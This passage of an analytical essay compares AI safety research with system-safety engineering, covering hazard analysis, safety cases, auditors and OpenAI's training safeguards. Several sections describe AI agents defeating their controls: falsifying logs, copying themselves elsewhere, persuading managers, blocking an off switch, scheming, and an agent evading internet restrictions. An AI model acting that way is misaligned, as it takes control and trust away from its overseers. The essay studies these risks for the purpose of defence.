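The critics' main target is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others that introduced many machine-learning researchers to the subject. The paper sorts accidents by where they begin in the machine's design. In its example of a cleaning robot, breaking a vase (a side effect) and hiding a mess (reward hacking) both come from a wrong objective, while the robot goes uncorrected when its objective is right but takes a lot of effort to check.

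The remaining problems are dangerous experiments and habits that don't suit a new building, and both arise in learning. Boing Boing's *Cataloging the problems facing AI researchers* (2016) quotes an example of the first, in which a robot should not experiment with putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

All these accidents start in the objective or the training. Amodei and his colleagues defined accidents as harmful behaviour that may emerge when people specify the wrong objective, are careless about the learning process, or "commit other machine learning related errors". A safety engineer who heard about the wet mop would probably start with the building and take precautions that don't require the robot to learn anything. She would cover the outlets, fit a breaker that cuts the current when water gets in, and keep the robot out of rooms where neither was possible.

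Amodei and his colleagues did suggest some outside controls, such as isolating a learning program from the signal that rewards it. They also had a reason to concentrate on the robot, since people will want to use such machines in millions of unprepared buildings, and a robot that understood electricity would be safe in more of them. But the engineer's measures would have been available immediately.

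In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe compared the 2016 list with past accidents. They accepted that its vocabulary described some of what had gone wrong, but argued that understanding the rest would require a "socio-technical" approach, which treats the software, the people around it and their institutions as one system.

One of their cases is predictive policing, in which a model uses past records to estimate where crime will occur. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, but police patrol one twice as heavily and so record twice as many offences there. The model learns from these records and recommends more patrols in that neighbourhood. Officers then make more arrests there, and their reports become new training data. Developers can adjust the model's outputs to make them fairer, but officers still decide whom to stop, and the same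 neighbourhood may still end up with more arrests.

The 2016 vocabulary fits the health-care model better than the policing one. "Wrong objective" fairly describes predicting costs when a clinic wants to know who is ill, and the developers could fix that by choosing a better target. In the policing case, much of the remedy is up to the police. Raji and Dobbe also thought that designers should expect models to fail, so investigators should ask whether the fail-safes around them worked.

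### Dobbe's lessons from Leveson

Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, developed the argument at greater length in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. He drew seven lessons from Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* and applied each to AI. He found that neither research on AI systems nor proposals for regulating them had incorporated these lessons.

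Some of the lessons concern the difference between reliability and safety. Leveson wrote that nearly all the serious software accidents of the previous twenty years came from flawed requirements, and very few from coding errors. In the worst cases, nobody understood what the software should do, or even what it should not do. Dobbe thought large language models were an extreme example, because their developers sell them for almost any purpose and so can't write down what each purpose requires.

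Other lessons are about people and organisations. When an operator makes a mistake, Leveson asks what in the operator's surroundings made it likely. Organisations under pressure to save money drift predictably towards greater risk, so they can watch for the drift. Blame discourages people from sharing information that could prevent the next accident.

Dobbe's most useful tool for designers is a list of four conditions that any controller must meet, whether it is a thermostat, a pilot or a government department. The controller needs a goal that includes the limits it must respect, a way to act on the thing it controls, a way to observe that thing's state, and an accurate model of how that thing behaves. Leveson found that accidents often happen when the controller's model no longer matches reality.

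Dobbe applied the conditions to a scandal in the Netherlands, where the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefits fraud. The Dutch data protection agency found that officials had used a system that scored people for risk. Many families fell deeply into debt or lost their homes, and some people killed themselves. By his analysis, the system could affect families' lives but based its scores on illegitimate information. Its designers had not modeled what a false accusation would do to a household, and its goals included no safeguard against one. If they had treated a false accusation as a hazard, they would have had to provide some way to appeal.

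The analysis is persuasive, although Dobbe made it knowing the outcome. Whether Leveson's method would have prevented the scandal depends on whether somebody in the department would have listed that hazard beforehand. Dobbe warned that it would be "naive" to expect the older strategies to transfer easily to AI, because AI systems are so flexible and fail in so many ways. He thought the method might be most useful for showing when not to use AI at all.

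### The International AI Safety Report

Three years later, Dobbe criticised a more prominent work, the *International AI Safety Report*. Published in January 2025, it surveyed the risks of general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks, in nearly 300 pages. The 96 experts who wrote it included a panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Dobbe published his reply within about a week, before a summit of governments in Paris.

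Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, examined the definitions in the International AI Safety Report. The report defined the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs", and counted models, filters and user interfaces as parts of a system, but not the people using it. Dobbe argued that with these definitions, the report's experts were bound to look for safety in the model and to mistake safety for reliability. The report did recommend system safety as an approach, but not in its executive summary.

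He gave an example for each half of the distinction. Face-recognition systems have become steadily more accurate, and a government that wants to persecute a minority can do more harm with an accurate one. Weather forecasts, which increasingly come from AI models, are often wrong, but aircraft still fly safely because crews compare the forecast with current measurements and train for sudden changes.

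The experts themselves had concluded that no existing method could reliably prevent even plainly unsafe outputs. Dobbe took this as a reason to stop depending on the model and to design the surrounding system so that a bad output does no harm. Where that isn't possible, he advised people running safety-critical services to use simpler models or something else. He concluded that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron.

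That goes further than his argument requires. Nobody can say that an ordinary computer, which is also a general-purpose machine, is safe for every use, but engineers approve particular computers for particular jobs in aircraft and hospitals. The same reasoning would allow a hospital to use a general-purpose model for a defined task with suitable controls, but it would not support a company's claim that the model itself is safe.

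### What developers mean by "safe"

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), a report for the security firm Trail of Bits, Heidy Khlaaf argued that AI developers had replaced the engineering meaning of "safety" with a more convenient one. Engineers use the word for preventing a system from harming people, property or the environment. Many AI researchers use it for alignment, meaning that a system does what people want, which engineers treat as meeting requirements rather than as safety.

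She illustrated the difference with a self-driving car. One requirement is that the car get into the correct lane for an approaching turn. A separate safety requirement forbids it to cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or swerve at more than two metres per second squared. A car that always reached the correct lane by cutting in front of cyclists would meet the first requirement but break the second. Khlaaf wrote that developers who treat the two as the same can neglect safety while believing they have dealt with it. Even when a system is built with good intentions, someone has to check whether fulfilling them could cause harm.

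OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), which announced the cleaning-robot paper, uses the wording Khlaaf objected to when it describes the research as ensuring that machine-learning systems "operate as intended". But the robot in the paper breaks the vase while carrying out its stated objective, so Amodei and his colleagues had considered harm from a machine that does as it was told. Khlaaf's criticism is strongest where the person giving the instructions doesn't care who gets hurt. Dobbe's accurate face-recognition system is dangerous to everyone but its owner because it is perfectly aligned with the owner's intentions.

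Engineers themselves took some time to learn that a system can be unsafe even when no part fails. Carmakers now have a separate standard for the safety of a vehicle's intended functions, because their traditional methods dealt mainly with parts that break and they assumed that a car working as intended was safe.

Khlaaf also thought AI developers had borrowed the wrong tools. Failure modes and effects analysis, for instance, lists the ways each part could fail and how often. It suits hardware, because engineers can measure how long a valve lasts. Software does not wear out, and a mistake in its design will cause the same failure whenever the same circumstances recur. In computer security, "red teaming" means staging an attack to find out whether an organisation notices and responds. AI laboratories use the term for trying to provoke harmful outputs from a model, which she compared to ordinary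 stress testing.

Her own proposal came from self-driving cars, whose engineers write down the conditions in which a car can operate, such as motorways in clear weather. She wanted AI developers to do the same for each use of a general model. Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design under particular rules, not vehicles in general. She argued that assessors should likewise evaluate a language model one application at a time, because nobody can assess it for every conceivable task.

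Khlaaf acknowledged that much of the older discipline doesn't fit machine learning. Engineers have no established way to measure how often a model will fail, and many of the techniques that give them confidence in ordinary programs don't work on models. She attributed this to the fact that developers design how a model learns but not what it learns. Her concession supports some of what Soares and Byrnes had said.

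The meaning of "safety" is still in dispute. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) begins by defining AI safety as any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. It then describes two trends that conflict with this definition: framing the field's goal as preventing catastrophes from future systems, and increasingly treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. So safety engineering, the discipline Khlaaf prefers, may also leave out some useful work.

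### Disasters and the organisations behind them

Kroll and colleagues made the case most recently, in July 2026. Their title adapts that of Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on the car industry, *Unsafe at Any Speed*, using AUC (area under the curve), a common score for how well a model performs on a test. They blamed part of the separation on the belief that AI is a completely new kind of technology that old ideas of safety don't apply to, and they named Bostrom and Yudkowsky among those who hold it.

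Their evidence comes from the histories of well-known disasters, which they grouped under six failings that organisations repeat: poor perception of risk, bad incentives, constant hurry, suppression of bad news, trust in safe components, and pushing responsibility onto operators. Silicon Valley Bank is their example of suppressed bad news. Its risk department tested the bank's finances against a rise in interest rates and found that its bonds were vulnerable, and the bank responded by changing the assumptions in the model. About two and a half years later it had to sell bonds at a loss, its customers rushed to withdraw their money, and it collapsed.

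They cite the American submarine USS *Scorpion* as an example of hurry. Under Cold War pressure, the Navy cut safety-critical work from its overhaul to return it to service sooner. They write that it is the only ship covered by the Navy's special hull inspection programme to have been lost in an accident. At Chernobyl, the operators ran a safety test late at night because nearby factories had needed the power earlier to meet their production quotas.

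Kroll and colleagues then matched each failing with a habit of the AI industry. Companies talk of a race, release products quickly, treat scores on standard tests as evidence of safety, and give safety reviewers no power to stop a release. When a person has to check a system's work, that person takes the blame for its mistakes. A nurse who has to approve a chatbot's recommendations, for example, becomes responsible for catching a dangerous prescription.

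The disasters are much better documented than the parallels, many of which get only a phrase in a table. Kroll and colleagues also chose cases that ended badly, and plenty of organisations are hurried and dislike bad news without causing a disaster. A laboratory therefore can't use these histories to work out how much each habit raises its risk. The histories do show how a warning can fail inside an organisation. The bank is a good example because its first test worked, and a more accurate one would not have helped while the managers were free to change the assumptions.

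They were equally sceptical of the obvious remedies. In experiments, assigning someone to argue against a plan has had limited effect when the others knew the dissent was only part of the procedure. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, several engineers warned repeatedly about launching in the cold, but their managers went ahead. Critics inside an organisation therefore need protection and some power over the decision.

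### Neglect on both sides

MIT has made *Engineering a Safer World* free to read online, so ignorance of it was avoidable. Some people in AI safety also noticed a wider gap in the field's knowledge. In *Key Issues In Near-Term AI Safety Research*, Alignment Forum contributor Aryeh Englander (2020) wrote that AI safety researchers usually knew the related work in computer science. But he kept finding that many had never heard of the people who work on safety engineering and the testing of autonomous machines, a community he described as much larger and better established than their own.

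Safety engineers had gaps in their own knowledge. In *Stuart Russell on AI Safety ... "I don't know"*, a discussion on a mailing list for system safety specialists, Peter Ladkin wrote that perhaps one or two of the people he knew who were drafting AI standards had any experience with AI when they started. He did not blame them for not knowing at first, but he expected them to learn. He compared the situation to someone telling programmers how to build a compiler, which translates programs into machine instructions, without understanding the grammar of programming languages.

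Each side's ignorance made the other side more likely to ignore it. Some safety engineers assume that their methods will work unchanged on advanced AI, or deny that it presents any new danger. An alignment researcher who knows that these engineers are wrong may dismiss everything else they know, including how to decide who can stop a launch and what evidence a launch requires.

### Machines that work against their controls

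An alignment researcher could accept the critics' account of the health-care model and the Dutch benefits system and still say that they missed the main problem, which is a machine that acts to defeat its safeguards. Yudkowsky's robot, for example, can raise its score by keeping people away from the off switch. Nothing like this happens in the health-care and benefits examples, where the clinic's model, for instance, does not hide patients from the nurse.

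The critics say little about whether a machine might work against its controls. Dobbe's 2025 response mentions loss of control only in passing, where it appears with bias and unreliability in a list of the malfunctions that the international report covers. Kroll and colleagues "reject questions of risk 'from AI'", especially when such questions draw attention away from how harm arises in real systems. That is a reason to work on other problems first, but it does not show that a machine could never work against its controls.

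Dobbe's four conditions can at least describe the danger. For example, an employee who supervises an AI agent that looks after a company's computers might be able to observe it only through its logs, which the agent could alter. She could cancel its account, but it might have copied itself to another machine. Her understanding of it would depend partly on its own explanations. Even her goals could change if the agent persuaded her managers that the restrictions cost too much. A radiation machine can also produce a false reading, but only by accident, whereas an AI agent might look for the weakest safeguard or defeat several at once to reach a goal.

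An analyst using Leveson's method would list a false log as a hazard whatever its cause, and could then ask for a log on a separate machine the agent can't reach. But she couldn't use the method to tell whether a very capable agent could reach it anyway. That is a question for security specialists, who assume an intelligent opponent, as Yudkowsky did.

Khlaaf comes closest to addressing this. She distinguished safety, which protects the world from a system, from security, which protects a system from hostile outsiders. An agent that attacks its own controls doesn't fit neatly into either category, since the hostile party is inside the system and is also the thing that might harm the world. But she regarded a security threat as a kind of hazard and thought a safety assessment could include threat analysis, so the problem has a place in the engineers' framework, though the threats she had in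 mind came from outside the model.

The critics therefore haven't answered the objection. But it excuses less of the neglect than it might seem to, because a company can't resist a hostile machine with technical defences alone. Somebody must read the separate log, recognise that something is wrong and have the authority to shut the agent down, even when the company badly wants it running. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department found and reported the danger, with nobody trying to deceive it, and the bank still failed.

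## Whether the older methods work on AI: hazard analysis and safety cases

Byrnes argued that engineers can't vouch for a machine until they understand it. His critics replied that engineers can put controls around a machine they don't understand. Several groups have tried the older methods of hazard analysis and safety cases on AI systems, mostly since 2024, so there is some evidence on who is right.

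### Hazard analysis of a sepsis alert

In STPA, the hazard analysis that Leveson developed with John Thomas, an analyst works back from the harm people want to avoid to the decisions that could cause it. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied it to three AI systems. One is an alert that a Dutch team is designing for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in premature babies. A simple statistical model estimates how likely sepsis is before a doctor has any reason to suspect it. The alert prompts the doctor to order tests early, but she makes the final decision.

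The analyst begins by listing losses, the outcomes that people with a stake in the system want to avoid. For the alert, Rismani and her co-authors listed the death or injury of a baby, wasted time, damage to a physician's reputation and the loss of patients' privacy. The analyst then draws a boundary around what the people involved can control. A company repairing a roof, for example, can put a fence along its edge but can't fence the neighbour's roof. Next, the analyst names the hazards inside the boundary, such as a clinician on the ward misdiagnosing a baby.

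Next she draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Each controller sends instructions to what it controls and receives feedback from it. The doctor decides on a baby's tests and treatment, and gets feedback from the baby's condition, the laboratory results and the alert. But the diagram depends on hospital policy. The alert is only feedback if doctors may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the program is in effect controlling them, though the staff may still call it a decision aid.

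The analyst then looks for unsafe control actions. For each instruction, she considers what would happen if the controller failed to give it, gave it when it wasn't needed, gave it too early or too late, or kept it up for the wrong length of time. A doctor waiting for the alert might order a blood test several hours late. The doctor might also order too many tests, and a very small baby has little blood to spare. The analyst writes down each unsafe action with the circumstances that make it dangerous, such as "the doctor orders no test when the baby looks unwell and the alert is silent".

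Finally she works out loss scenarios, the reasons a competent person might do this. The doctor may believe that the alert catches every case. The developers may have unknowingly trained the model on records from a hospital that takes measurements differently. Each scenario leads to a safety requirement. The screen might have to show how often the model misses a case, or the ward might have to keep up its routine checks whether or not the alert fires.

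An example shows why the checks matter. Suppose 100 babies on a ward develop sepsis over several years. The doctors would notice 80 early without help, and the alert catches 75. If the doctors' mistakes and the model's are unrelated, they both miss only five babies. If the doctors come to trust the alert so much that they stop looking, they miss 25, five more than before the hospital installed it. Testing the model alone would not reveal the difference, because it catches 75 per cent in both cases.

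### What the three case studies found

The second system in the study was a learning program being developed in Canada. It adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes who wear an artificial pancreas, and no person approves each dose. The third was the kind of image generator that some artists use to draft storyboards for videos. Rismani met two researchers every month for eight months to understand the insulin program. For the image generators, she interviewed eight people and ran a workshop with 15 participants, including developers and artists. She did the analyses herself, checked the hazards against published research and with specialists, and had her co-authors review the results.

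Rismani and colleagues were able to apply every step of STPA to all three systems. The search for unsafe control actions needed the least change. The list of losses needed the most, because AI can cause harms that people don't agree about. Everyone regards a plane crash as a loss, but the losses for the image generators included creativity and diversity, and some users would deny that a machine had taken either from them.

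Their treatment of opaque models is relevant to the dispute with Byrnes. Developers told the analysts that they could see and control little of what their models learned internally, so a boundary drawn tightly around the model was of limited use. The analysts instead drew it around the decisions people make before and after the model runs. Someone chooses the training pictures, someone sets how strictly a filter screens the images, and the artist writes the request and decides whether to publish the result. Any of these people can prevent a harmful image from spreading without knowing how the model generated it.

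This supports the commenters who told Byrnes that engineers could start from the unwanted outcomes. But the analysts found "use of the platform" too vague to examine, so they narrowed the analysis to making and sharing one particular output, such as a storyboard. An analysis of storyboards doesn't cover someone who uses the same generator to fake a news photograph.

The researchers also had to add a kind of loss scenario that the standard method doesn't usually cover. An autopilot doesn't normally gain new abilities after engineers approve it, but an AI model can do things that nobody considered when choosing its safeguards if its developers retrain it or its users find new uses for it.

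The study is a limited test of the method. The people who adapted STPA also judged how well it worked, and Dobbe already advocated the method. Nobody analysed the same systems with a rival method, and no second analyst independently checked whether the same hazards would turn up. Rismani and colleagues acknowledged that the results depend on the analyst's values and suggested that several analysts compare their lists. They tried out their guideline, PHASE, with students in a graduate course. The hospital alert and the insulin program were still in development, so there was no accident record to compare with the predictions. None of the three systems was an AI agent that pursues tasks on its own, but the researchers expected their diagrams to help with agents by showing where nobody has control.

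The study shows that STPA can be applied to AI systems and raises questions that testing the model would not. Whether it prevents accidents is still unknown. STPA also takes time and expertise, and Rismani and her co-authors doubted that companies would adopt it unless they already valued safety enough to pay for it.

### Leveson's readers in AI safety

Leveson's work has also begun to appear in introductory reading on AI safety. A chapter of Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (2024) treats AI safety as part of safety engineering and draws lessons from aircraft and nuclear power stations. It covers principles of safe design and how to handle rare events with enormous consequences. The reading list starts with Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* and includes Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, two books by Nassim Taleb on rare events, and the safety policy of the AI company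 Anthropic.

The Future of Life Institute's survey cited Perrow only in passing, but Hendrycks's textbook recommends him to students as part of their technical education. Students who learn the field from this textbook will hear of Leveson early, whereas people who learned it from the forums ten years ago probably didn't. But reading about safe design doesn't teach anyone to carry out a hazard analysis.

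A contributor to LessWrong has gone further and used Leveson's ideas to analyse how people might lose control of AI. The contributor had modelled this risk in 2024 at the British government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, where the modellers started from one of Leveson's general diagrams. The diagram shows a chain of control that runs from government and regulators through company managers to the dangerous process itself. The AI version has the agent at the bottom, the people who develop and monitor it above, and company leaders and society above them. At each level the analyst considers what the people there can see, understand, decide and do.

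The contributor pointed out that AI differs from other dangerous technology because it can act on the levels of control above it. An AI agent might help defeat a law that would restrict it, whereas a chemical plant can't lobby its regulator. Even an obedient agent can weaken those controls, because a company that automates most of its research has fewer employees left to notice a bad decision and object to it. On this view, people would lose control through a series of breaches, each making the next easier, and an analyst could look for the early ones.

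This partly answers the complaint that safety engineers ignore machines that work against their controls, because the diagram shows which controls such a machine could attack.

### Safety cases

After a hazard analysis, somebody still has to decide whether to go ahead. In many industries the developer has to write a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Operators of offshore oil and gas installations in Britain have had to produce them under regulations of 1992. Regulators who use safety cases set a goal and leave the company to show how it has met it, instead of prescribing the design in detail. By 2014 about three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety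 case set out as a diagram, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it and evidence at the bottom.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) adapted safety cases to advanced AI in *Safety Cases*. In their framework, a company first defines the whole system it wants to deploy, including the models, other software and the staff who review flagged outputs. It lists the outcomes it must prevent, such as theft of the model, and justifies its assumptions about the setting. It then divides the system into smaller parts and argues that none is likely to cause a catastrophe, alone or together. The framework's outline comes from traditional methods such as failure modes and effects analysis, which Khlaaf considered a poor fit for software.

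Clymer and his co-authors described four kinds of argument, which they expected developers to move through in order as AI became more powerful. The inability argument is that the AI system couldn't cause a catastrophe even if nobody restrained it. Developers who can't show this may use the control argument, which is that safeguards would prevent the catastrophe. The trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause a catastrophe but won't, because it reliably behaves as intended. In the deference argument, people rely on the judgement of AI advisers that they have good reason to believe.

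An inability argument is the simplest to illustrate. Suppose a company wants to offer a coding assistant for six months, and one outcome it must prevent is the assistant copying itself to an outside computer. The company's main claim is that the assistant can't do this. It argues that the assistant would first have to obtain its own weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), then rent a server and get itself running there. For each step, a red team designs a test that should be easier than the real task. Engineers also train the assistant on examples of people renting servers, to bring out any hidden ability. The assistant still fails all 50 attempts, and the record of those attempts is the evidence.

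Each part of this argument can fail. The extra training may not have brought out everything the assistant can do, or an update may improve it during the six months. Clymer and colleagues thought it particularly hard to show that the red team was as inventive as the users, who might connect the assistant to software the team had not considered.

The number of attempts also matters. An assistant that succeeds one time in 20 would still have about an 8 per cent chance of failing 50 independent attempts in a row. To be 95 per cent sure that it succeeds less than once in a thousand attempts, the company would need to see it fail about 3,000 times in a row. A convincing inability argument therefore depends less on counting failures than on showing that the tests are much easier than the real task.

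Control arguments account for an intelligent opponent, which most of the engineers' criticism of AI safety leaves out. Clymer and his co-authors assumed that some AI systems and users would look for the best way to cause a catastrophe, and wanted a red team to try this in their place. Trustworthiness is harder to establish, because a system might behave well during testing while waiting for a better chance to misbehave. They graded 16 example arguments on how soon developers could use them, how strong they were and whether they would still work for very powerful AI, and none earned full marks on all three.

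### Bloomfield and Rushby's objections

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) assessed the AI safety frameworks then in use from an engineering perspective. Both had helped invent structured safety cases. They had been writing about how to gain confidence in AI since the late 1980s, when CPSR was at its largest, but they described themselves as outsiders to AI research.

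They summarised how engineers approve something like an autopilot in eight steps. The engineers describe the aircraft and its surroundings, state what the autopilot must do, and look for hazards. They write safety requirements, for example that no single fault may cause a catastrophe, and check that these deal with all the hazards. They specify how the autopilot will work only after this check, then verify that the finished product meets the safety requirements. Finally, they write a safety case explaining why all this is enough.

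According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify the finished system, though the industry mostly relies on slow and fairly elementary methods such as code reviews and testing. The failures behind accidents all began with requirements that missed a hazard. On the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the engineers had not dealt with the possible failure of a single sensor. This makes the neglect of hazard analysis in the early AI safety agendas look more serious.

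None of the company or national frameworks Bloomfield and Rushby examined mentioned hazards, requirements or protective architecture in this sense. Developers tested their models by trying to provoke bad behaviour, then trained them further to correct it. Bloomfield and Rushby compared this to "the fox guarding the henhouse", because it leaves the model responsible for its own safety. Engineers who can't fully trust a component add a guard, a simpler device that they can check thoroughly. A nuclear reactor's protection system reads a few quantities such as temperature, pressure and flow, and can shut the reactor down without a detailed model of the core.

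Deciding what a guard should measure is harder for an AI agent that writes programs than for a reactor, because no single reading corresponds to the reactor's temperature. But a guard could block connections to outside computers or limit how much money the agent spends without interpreting its intentions. It would not prevent harm the agent did through permitted actions, such as giving bad advice.

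Bloomfield and Rushby, like Khlaaf, acknowledged that learned models are hard to verify and that nobody can assess a general-purpose model for every use. They concluded that whoever builds an application must do much of the assessment. This agrees with Rismani's experience, since she had to narrow her analysis to one use of an image generator.

### Whether AI companies only borrowed the name

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York examined the safety cases that AI researchers had written since 2024. They found that the researchers had borrowed the term, the basic idea and the justification that safety cases work in dangerous industries. But if AI researchers leave out the methods those industries use, that success is no longer a reason to expect safety cases to work for AI.

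The largest difference is when the work begins. Clymer and his co-authors focused on the decision to deploy a finished AI system. Engineers start a safety case at the beginning of development and keep it up to date until they retire the system. An aircraft's safety case includes the design decisions that reduced the danger, and tests, such as the impact of birds on a propeller, are only part of the evidence. For AI, Feakins and his co-authors wanted developers to record decisions as early as the choice of training data, and to consider the dangers of a new design before building it.

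The engineers' example concerns chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A model learns something about these weapons from its training data, which is too large for developers to remove all such information. Developers can reduce the danger by training the model on people's judgements of its answers, but users still find ways around this, so developers also teach the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. A named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. AI companies already do most of this. The engineers would add a written explanation of how each measure addresses a particular danger, and a person accountable for the remaining risk.

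The remaining risk can be large by the standards of other industries. Feakins and his co-authors mention that OpenAI and Apollo Research used that second method to cut the rate of scheming in their tests from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. If ordinary tasks gave the model as many opportunities to scheme as the tests did, a rate of 1 per cent would mean 10,000 cases in a million tasks. Aviation engineers must show that they expect no catastrophic failure of a given kind in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type.

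Some of the other complaints are less convincing. Clymer and his colleagues suggested that regulators should read a "risk case", which argues that a system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and his colleagues objected that Britain's Ministry of Defence had considered risk cases and rejected them. Regulators might still find one useful when the company knows far more about its product than they do. The York researchers also criticised the suggestion that some safety cases should become fixed standards, though elsewhere they called for AI industry standards like those for cars.

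They acknowledged that extreme risks are a problem for engineers' usual practice of combining the probability of a harm with its severity. If the harm is human extinction, its severity may seem infinite, and then even a negligible probability makes the risk unacceptable. They turned to a British rule that a company must reduce a risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. The rule only helps if people put a finite value on what they could lose. Even then, it is very demanding. A measure that cut the chance of everyone dying by one in a million would save, on average, about 8,000 of the 8 billion people now alive, and very few safety measures would cost grossly more than that is worth.

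Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, opposed safety cases for a different reason. He thought they would harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues replied that engineers call this danger "paper safety", in which a company writes a safety case to confirm a decision it has already made. They thought basing the safety case on risk management throughout development would avoid this. But the older industries still had to warn one another about paper safety after decades of practice, so a careful method alone doesn't remove the temptation.

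### Auditors

A safety case can persuade only the company that wrote it until an outsider reads it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed that independent auditors examine the leading AI companies, with access to confidential information about their models, computing resources and decisions. The auditors would check a company's claims and assess its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

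Their proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they equated with the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company. The researchers recommended the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies and thought the top two were not yet feasible.

The auditors would look at the whole organisation, including AI systems that only employees use. Their conclusions would lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer held, for example because the company had changed the model. For much the same reason, the York researchers wanted safety cases that stay up to date, and Rismani had found that new abilities could make old safeguards inadequate.

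Brundage and his co-authors took much of their institutional model from accounting. They wanted an "auditor of auditors" like the American board that oversees company auditors, and they worried about auditors whose income depends on the companies they inspect. Financial auditors usually begin with accounts that the company has prepared. If AI auditors began with the company's own list of risks, they could confirm every claim and still miss a hazard that nobody had listed. To prevent this, the proposal lets auditors set their own criteria, but they would still need something like Leveson's method to decide what to look for.

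### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI made the first detailed commitment to safety cases for training on 28 September 2026, shortly after it paused work on its most capable models because an agent had got round its internet restrictions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* would require structured safety documents before a company continues any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubted that it could make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of ability makes AI systems more complex in unexpected ways.

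The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists many of the measures. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, and should strengthen the sandboxes, or sealed environments, in which it trains. They should store the agents' records so that nobody can alter them. A monitoring system should alert an employee to dangerous behaviour and automatically pause the training run before harm occurs.

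According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, several senior managers would review each safety case under OpenAI's proposal, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them could veto the training run. The managers in charge of the training would be accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a serious alert within a set time, the run would pause automatically.

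Leveson's students would recognise several of these measures. Unalterable records protect the feedback that a human controller needs, and an automatic pause takes effect if the controller doesn't act. The veto gives safety staff a power that Silicon Valley Bank's risk department lacked. But everyone with a veto works for the company, and some are responsible for the research a veto would interrupt.

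In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi wasn't sure the proposal would be enough but thought it would be far better than current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full.

The September guidelines covered reinforcement learning and left out deployment, the stage Clymer and his co-authors had concentrated on. By 18 November OpenAI had a broader process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and from there to the public. OpenAI's most advanced models now train without live access to the internet. During training, when the company is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring. As a model gets wider access, alignment and controls on the system matter more.

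Cutting off the internet is the kind of guard Bloomfield and Rushby recommended, since it doesn't depend on what the model is trying to do. OpenAI doesn't assume the block will hold, so it has teams of its strongest models keep trying to get past it so that engineers can find the gaps first. Engineers checking a reactor's protection system have to consider faults and accidents, but they don't have to consider a reactor that searches for a way past it.

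These changes affect what the company does before a model is finished, so it has borrowed more than a name. OpenAI has also accepted delays, and it held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that had not met its standards. But it announced that decision at about the same time as its first guidelines for safety cases, so the decision is better evidence that its tests could stop a release than that safety cases could.

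OpenAI has since suggested that other companies should accept a similar duty. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from 1 December, describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. Before a model passed each agreed level of ability, its developer would have to show that adequate safeguards were in place. At the first level, the main requirement would be that people could still monitor what the model was doing.

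The proposal leaves open who would enforce this. OpenAI wants to set the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepted that laboratories can't easily compare their scores and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published scores with its own code, so outsiders can't check them. A regulator would therefore have trouble telling when a company had to submit a safety case. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi, and common measurements would be an obvious place for it to start.

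Aviation's methods have a long record. When an aircraft crashes, investigators can trace the engineers' reasoning back to the requirement that was wrong, and the industry can correct it in every later design. AI safety cases are too new for anyone to have learned much from them in this way. Investigators could do the same after an AI accident, but only if the company had written down beforehand why it thought the system was safe and let them read that explanation.

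## Whether the separation had a cost: two findings reached twice

AI safety researchers may have lost little by neglecting the older work if they later reached its conclusions themselves. They did so on at least two subjects: what a proof about a program can establish about the world, and whether several imperfect safeguards can be combined into a good one. Each subject has a well-known treatment from the 1980s and a recent one by AI researchers, and comparing them can show whether the repetition wasted time, produced a better argument or did neither.

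### Smith and the moon

Brian Cantwell Smith, CPSR's first president, wrote his best-known essay, *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), for a congress of doctors opposed to nuclear war. The congress opened in Budapest on 28 June 1985, the day Parnas resigned from the missile-defence panel. Other CPSR writers had mentioned the moonrise in passing, but Smith worked out what it meant for computer science.

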